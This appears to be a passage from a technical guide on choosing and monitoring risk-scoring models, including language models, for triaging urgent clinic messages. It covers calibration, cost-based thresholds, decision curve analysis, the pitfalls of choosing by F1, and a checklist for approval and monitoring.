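The clinic needs good probabilities if it wants to estimate how many urgent patients it misses. At a threshold of 0.5, S leaves 900 messages unflagged. Its probabilities for them add up to only 3.6 urgent messages, but the doctor found 30. A manager who trusted those probabilities would estimate recall at about 96%, when it is 70%. At the same threshold, L leaves 960 messages unflagged, and its probabilities for them add up to 66, which is exactly the number of urgent ones.

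Accurate probabilities also matter if patients or doctors see them. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. If its probabilities are much too high, it gives couples false hope, however well it ranks them. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review about infections in dialysis patients, describes a model that predicts a 60% risk of treatment failure when the true risk is 30%. Doctors might remove a catheter needlessly, and the patient could permanently lose that form of dialysis.

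A nurse may also combine the score with other evidence. Suppose S gave a message a score of 0.01, and the patient mentions on the phone a symptom that is five times as common in urgent cases as in non-urgent ones. Multiplying the odds by 5 raises the probability from 0.01 to about 0.05. But 8% of the messages with this score are urgent, so the same update should start from 0.08, which gives about 0.30.

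Calibration alone doesn't make such combinations safe. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez have shown that a person with extra information can't always find the best policy from calibrated predictions, as noted in the statistics blog post *calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024). For instance, if the patient's message had already mentioned the symptom, the nurse would be counting it twice.

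### Work out the threshold from the costs

Write F for the cost of a false alarm, M for the cost of a miss and p for the probability that a case is positive. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is at least as good when pM ≥ (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p ≥ F / (F + M)

Suppose the clinic considers a missed urgent message as bad as 20 needless call-backs. Then F = 1, M = 20 and the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048.

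| Model and threshold | Flagged | False alarms | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S as it stands, 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 630 |
| S as it stands, 0.048 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 630 |
| S recalibrated, 0.048 | 400 | 306 | 6 | 426 |
| S with its threshold retuned to 0.01 | 400 | 306 | 6 | 426 |
| L, 0.5 | 40 | 6 | 66 | 1,326 |
| L, 0.048 | 400 | 306 | 6 | 426 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 900 |

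Moving S's threshold from 0.5 to 0.048 doesn't change any decisions, because S gives no scores between 0.01 and 0.98. The loss comes from the 300 messages that S scores at 0.01. Calling all these patients would prevent 24 misses, removing 480 units of loss, but add 276 false alarms, adding 276 units. The total loss would fall by 204 units.

L reaches the lower cost without labelled messages, provided the clinic doesn't leave the threshold at 0.5. With S, the clinic needs labels, either to recalibrate the scores or to search for the lowest-cost threshold on the original ones. The temperature, Platt and isotonic maps fitted earlier all raise the group above 0.048, though Platt scaling raises it only to 0.051.

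Recalibrating and retuning produce the same labels here, but retuning leaves the probabilities wrong. With its threshold at 0.01, S still predicts 0.6 urgent messages among the 600 it leaves unflagged, when there are actually 6. A retuned threshold also suits only one trade-off between misses and false alarms. If the clinic later decides that a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.091. The clinic could apply this threshold directly to the recalibrated probabilities, and the group at 0.08 would no longer be flagged. With the original scores, it would have to search the labelled data again for a new threshold.

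M is the loss from missing a positive case minus the loss from catching it. Suppose a call-back is a loss of 1 unit whether or not the patient needs it, and leaving an urgent message until Monday is a loss of 21. M is then 21 − 1 = 20. The threshold is again 1/21, the loss from a call-back divided by the loss it prevents. Forgetting to subtract the call-back matters more when the two losses are close. If the delay were a loss of 2 units, the correct threshold would be 1/2, but someone who entered 2 for M would get 1/3.

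Many interventions prevent only part of the harm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, consider a drug that lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% chance of an equally serious side effect. The treatment threshold is a 10% risk, where the drug's expected benefit equals its expected harm, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

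Staff who find it hard to say how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm can instead decide how many people they would check to find one real case. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That sets the threshold at 10% and makes a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a nurse who would call at most 21 patients to reach one urgent case has chosen a threshold of 1/21.

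The cost threshold may flag more cases than staff can handle. At a threshold of 0.048, the nurses would have to make 400 calls per 1,000 messages. If they have time for only 100, the shortage costs the clinic 204 units with S. A manager can weigh that cost against the price of more nursing hours.

### Compare the model with flagging everyone or no one

Vickers and Elkin proposed decision curve analysis in 2006 to show whether using a model does more good than harm. Its central quantity is net benefit. For TP true positives and FP false positives among N cases, at threshold t,

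net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) converts false alarms into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 1/21 it is 1/20, so 20 false alarms cancel the benefit of finding one urgent message. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside the curves for flagging everything and for flagging nothing, which always has a net benefit of 0. The table gives some points on the clinic's curves, multiplied by 1,000 so that the unit is urgent messages per 1,000 messages.

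| Threshold | S as it stands | S recalibrated | L | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 81.6 |
| 0.048 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 55.0 |
| 0.10 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.20 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 61.3 | −125.0 |

At a threshold of 0.048, recalibrating S is as beneficial as finding about ten more urgent messages with no extra false alarms. The benefit of using recalibrated S instead of calling everyone is equivalent to finding 23.7 urgent messages, or avoiding 23.7 × 20 = 474 needless calls.

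At a threshold of 0.02, S as it stands is worse than calling everyone without a model. Vickers and colleagues cite a real example, a study by Nam and colleagues in which a prostate cancer model did worse than a biopsy for every man with a raised blood test because it underestimated the risk. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison by Nam and colleagues in which the model with the higher AUROC (0.67 versus 0.61) was the one with some miscalibration. Neither AUROC nor calibration alone can settle such a case, but net benefit depends on both.

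Vickers and colleagues insist that the range of thresholds must be chosen first, from the harms of the two mistakes, and that the curve then shows which model is best within that range. Reading the best threshold off the curve is a common mistake. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* recalibrated its model before calculating net benefit, which is good practice. It used thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because these lie above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%. The base rate is a weak reason for a lower limit, though, because if the intervention is only closer observation, it might be worth giving at a risk of 2%.

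Vickers and colleagues also argue that a decision-maker should pick the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference isn't statistically significant, just as someone hurrying home would take the bus route that has been faster on average. This is reasonable when the choice can't wait. A clinic that can still label more messages should look at the interval first, because if it is wide, more data could change the choice.

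### Score models over a range of plausible costs

Few clinics can name a single cost ratio. Suppose the staff agree only that a miss is between 9 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold between 0.02 and 0.10. The clinic can then average the cost over that range alone. Flores and colleagues derived a simple formula for a range from a to b:

average cost = [mean of (y − clip(p))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a)

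The function "clip" raises any number below a to a and lowers any number above b to b. For the range from 0.02 to 0.10, S's four scores become 0.02, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.10, and outcomes of 0 and 1 become 0.02 and 0.10. The second mean is the score of a perfect forecaster.

| | Brier score, all thresholds | Average cost, 0.02 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| S as it stands | 0.058 | 0.0600 |
| S recalibrated | 0.046 | 0.0465 |
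| L | 0.050 | 0.0458 |

Recalibrated S has the best Brier score, but it outperforms L only at thresholds the clinic would never use. Within the clinic's range, the two are practically equal, so a clinic with enough labels to recalibrate S can choose between them on other grounds, such as privacy, which favours S.

Restricting the range of thresholds can reverse a comparison between models. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk. Doctors use such models to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen, but guidelines and studies put the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers had adapted one of the four models to a 2% threshold during training. It had by far the worst log loss and Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others). But between 1.66% and 3%, it had the lowest average cost, 0.00055 against 0.00066. A hospital could use it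 to decide who gets the drug but probably shouldn't use it to tell women their risk.

The base rate may also be uncertain. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues hold the costs fixed and average the net benefit over a range of base rates. They spread the weight evenly over the log odds, so if the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000.

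### When staff can tolerate very few false alarms

AUROC covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but a large screening programme can often use only the lowest ones. Suppose a company checks 100,000 messages a day for threats of violence. About 10 contain real threats, and staff can read about 100 flagged messages a day. The false-alarm rate (the share of harmless messages flagged) can therefore be at most about 0.1%.

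Suppose two hypothetical models are available for this task. Model A scores half of the real threats above every harmless message but can't distinguish the other half from harmless messages. Model B's scores for threats and harmless messages follow overlapping bell curves of equal width, with threats scoring higher on average.

| | AUROC | Recall at 0.1% false alarms | Recall at 1% | Recall at 30% |
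|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 50% | 51% | 65% |
| Model B | 0.90 | 10% | 30% | 90% |

Model B has a much higher AUROC but would find only one threat a day, while A would find five. B's AUROC is higher because B does better at false-alarm rates so high that staff would have to read thousands of messages. A buyer should ask for recall at fixed low false-alarm rates, and for a ROC curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes performance at those rates visible.

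Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many negative cases. The clinic's test set has 900 non-urgent messages, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.11%. With 10,000 negatives, a rate of 0.1% would mean about ten false alarms, which would still give only a rough estimate.

### Is calibration necessary for good decisions?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that poor calibration makes a risk model misleading and potentially harmful. Their main example compares two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (AUROC 0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated their risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2-2011 would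 select 110. Doctors using NICE Framingham would therefore treat many men whose real risk was below the threshold.

*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) argues that discrimination determines the result of decisions on single cases. It disputes a common claim in the research literature that a hospital can use calibration to decide which of a model's diagnoses to pass to a doctor.

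The post's example is an image classifier that is right on half of its images. A second model estimates the probability that each answer is right, and the user discards low-confidence answers. The table shows four versions of this second model.

| Stated confidence for each half of the images | Actual accuracy in each half | Calibrated? | Accuracy on the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | Yes | 50% |
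| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | Yes | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | Yes | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | No | 80% |

The first version is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The last is badly overconfident, yet it sorts the answers as well as the best of the calibrated versions. To use that sorting, the user needs labelled images to find that the threshold should be between 0.7 and 0.9. Without labels, a user who wanted 80% accuracy would see an average confidence of 0.8 and keep every answer, but only half of them would be correct.

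The blog post's author agrees that calibration lets a user estimate average losses and set a threshold without labels. The heart disease example is such a case, because doctors applied an externally set 20% threshold to the stated risks. NICE Framingham's AUROC suggests that it would have found about as many future patients as QRISK2 if doctors had raised its threshold until it also selected 110 men per 1,000.

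The blog post and Van Calster and colleagues disagree mainly because they consider users in different situations. The blog post's argument for discrimination depends on having labelled cases from the place where the model will run and a single decision to tune. Van Calster and colleagues consider hospitals with different populations, where the threshold comes from the harms of treatment and patients hear their own risk. High-stakes screening is usually closer to the second situation. But a clinic has to label some messages anyway before it can approve a model, and it can use them to recalibrate. Poor calibration is therefore only a weak reason to reject S, though it is a good reason to recalibrate S before using it.

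The blog post also goes too far in saying that calibration "does not in any way guarantee good performance" on individual decisions. If a model is calibrated and the clinic uses the cost threshold, calibration guarantees that the net benefit is at least as high as that of flagging everything or flagging nothing. Every group that the model flags has an observed frequency of at least t, so flagging it adds to net benefit or leaves it unchanged, while flagging any group below t would reduce net benefit. S as it stands lacks this protection, which is why it does worse than calling everyone at a threshold of 0.02. The guaranteed minimum is low, though, since a program that gives every message the base rate also meets it.

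The word "discrimination" also needs care, because the blog post's proof concerns scores that always rise with the true probability of each case, and no real model achieves that. For real models, the order of cases near the threshold matters most, and AUROC may not reflect that order. For example, S has the higher AUROC, but L has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 0.10.

### Choosing by F1 can favour models that flag nearly everything

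A buyer who compares models only by their yes-or-no answers can end up with one that barely distinguishes between cases. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open language models (3 to 70 billion parameters) on four sets of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes came in pairs that differed in one sentence, which was correct in one note and contained a medical error in the other. Each model received one note at a time and labeled it as containing an error or not.

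Zhang and Beheshti counted how often a model got both notes of a pair right. Flipping a fair coin would get both right for 25% of pairs. Only 2 of the 15 models did better on average. The table gives averages over the four sets, with the coin and a constant answer for comparison.

| Model | Notes with errors that it flagged | Correct notes that it left unflagged | Both notes right |
|---|---|---|---|
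| Qwen 3-32B | 69% | 51% | 28% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47% | 74% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94% | 7% | 5% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always "error" | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When half the notes contain an error, flagging every note gives an F1 of 2/3, so a model can score well by flagging most of them. On the largest set, Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B had the three highest F1 scores, all above 0.65. They also had the three lowest rates of getting both notes in a pair right, between 4.5% and 5.9%, so a hospital that chose by F1 would have picked one of the weakest models by that measure.

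How often the models flagged errors also varied between datasets. Llama 3.1-70B flagged 78% of the notes in one English set and 41% in the Chinese set, although half of the notes in each contained an error. Readers also could not rely on the evidence that the models quoted. When a model flagged both a faulty note and its corrected version, it had usually cited the sentence with the error in the faulty note.

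These results apply to difficult tasks with balanced test sets. At the clinic's base rate of 10%, a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.18. If a model labels about 90% of both kinds of note correctly, it must get both notes right in at least 80% of pairs with one of each. Zhang and Beheshti tested only written yes-or-no answers, so their study doesn't show how well the models' probabilities would have ranked the notes. Gemma 3-4B might do better with a higher threshold on its answer-token probabilities.

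A service that returns only yes or no gives its users no threshold to adjust. In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) tried to reduce false alarms by telling two models that a false yes was worse than a false no. Llama-3.2-3B's precision fell from 0.87 to 0.76 on a grammar task, and GPT-4o-mini's precision hardly changed on either task.

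Yoon and colleagues had more success with a tournament. They showed the model two cases at a time, asked which was more likely to be positive, and used the chess rating system to turn the wins and losses into scores. On claims about clinical trials, Llama's F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.67 at the best cut-off. The researchers chose that cut-off on the test data, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The scores took 10 to 20 rounds to settle, and each round took about as much computation as classifying every case once. The scores only rank the cases, so a clinic would still have to calibrate them to get probabilities.

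### Six decision models with tuned thresholds

Decision models return a probability, so the user can tune the threshold. Husain and Saha compared six of them on 100 records of a software agent that handles apartment rentals. The models had to find records with an error, such as a failed booking, and people had labelled every record. For an automatic alarm, Husain and Saha wanted precision and recall of at least 80% each.

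Three models could meet both requirements at some threshold: Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions API. OpenAI's model separated faulty records from sound ones best. Jev, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and the smaller d1 could not meet them both at any threshold. Tuning helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped the three successful models, but it couldn't make up for those two models' weaker ordering of the records.

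The tuning method can be used for any screen. It works like cross-fitting, except that the program chooses a threshold instead of fitting a recalibration map. Each part of the data has the same share of positives, and the split is the same for all models. The program considers only thresholds that meet the minimum requirements on the cases used for tuning. If no threshold meets them, the program reports this instead of relaxing the requirements.

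With 100 records, the list of models that pass is uncertain. Even if half of the records contained errors, a measured recall of 80% would have a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. A model close to the passing mark could easily get the opposite result in another test.

Husain and Saha tuned for F1, which would be the wrong target for the clinic. S reaches its highest F1, 0.70, by flagging 100 messages, at a cost of 630 units. Flagging 400 messages lowers F1 to 0.38 but cuts the cost to 426. L's cost is 587 units at the threshold with its best F1 and also 426 at the cost threshold. Neither model could reach 80% precision and 80% recall at any one threshold. If the clinic required that, it would reject both models, although each saves it hundreds of needless calls compared with calling everyone.

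### Approving a model and watching it afterwards

The person approving a model will often find no evidence about how accurate its probabilities are. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of models for dosing a blood thinner, found no study that assessed calibration. In the review on dialysis infections, three studies assessed calibration in some form, but none reported the slope and intercept that another hospital would need to recalibrate the model. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers appendicitis in children, notes that developers seldom report net benefit either. The clinic should therefore plan to produce this evidence from its own messages.

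Evidence from another site can mislead people about whether a model's risk estimates will be too high or too low at their own. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for estimating the risk of narrowed heart arteries, developed at 18 centres where 31% of patients had the condition. In Innsbruck, its estimates were too high and too extreme, even though the higher share of patients with the condition there, 44%, would lead one to expect estimates that were too low. Only local data could reveal that correcting for the higher base rate would have made the estimates worse.

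After approval, the main danger is that nobody checks the unflagged cases. Nurses speak to the patients whose messages are flagged, so they soon learn which flags were false alarms, but they find out about missed patients only by chance. The clinic should have a doctor read a random sample of unflagged messages every month. If the clinic used S at a threshold of 0.5, a sample of 200 would contain about one urgent message according to S's probabilities, but the doctor would find about seven, far more than chance could explain.

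Patients and treatments also change. Van Calster and colleagues mention that European fertility clinics began transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more, which can make a model's old success rates wrong. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, the established scores gained acceptance partly because researchers kept checking and updating them. The maker of a hosted language model may also release a new version that scores the same message differently.

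The checklist below puts these steps in order. The clinic should finish the first step before anyone sees a result, so that nobody can choose the costs to suit a favourite model.

| Step | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | | |
| 1 | Write down what staff will do with the scores, how bad each mistake is, and the range of thresholds that follows. | The threshold is 0.5 or the one with the best F1, and nobody can say how many false alarms a miss is worth. |
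| 2 | Label a random sample of your own cases and set part of it aside. | The share of positives differs from that in daily work, or the sample has fewer than 100 positives. |
| 3 | Fix the model version, the prompt and the code that computes the score. | The same case gets a clearly different score a week later. |
| 4 | Recalibrate each model, or retune its threshold, on one part of the labelled cases. | The improvement disappears on the cases set aside. |
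| 5 | Compare the models on the cases set aside: by positives found if staff review a fixed number, otherwise by average cost over your range of thresholds. | A small change in the range, or a fresh bootstrap sample, changes which model leads. |
| Approving | | |
| 6 | Compare net benefit with that of flagging everything and flagging nothing. | The model does worse than either at a threshold you might use. |
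| 7 | Add up the probabilities of the unflagged cases and compare the total with the positives found among them. | The totals are far apart, as with S's 3.6 and 30. |
| 8 | Repeat steps 6 and 7 for each language, site and large group of patients. | One group has many more misses than its probabilities predict. |
| 9 | Check that staff can handle the expected number of flagged cases. | A backlog grows, or staff begin to skip flagged cases by their own rules. |
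| Monitoring | | |
| 10 | Label a random sample of unflagged cases every month. | The sample contains more positives than chance would explain. |
| 11 | Track the average score and the share of flagged cases every week, which needs no labels. | Either figure jumps without a known cause. |
| 12 | Repeat steps 4 to 8 after any change of model version, prompt or patient population, and name a person who can suspend the screen. | Nobody can say which version of the model the current threshold belongs to. |
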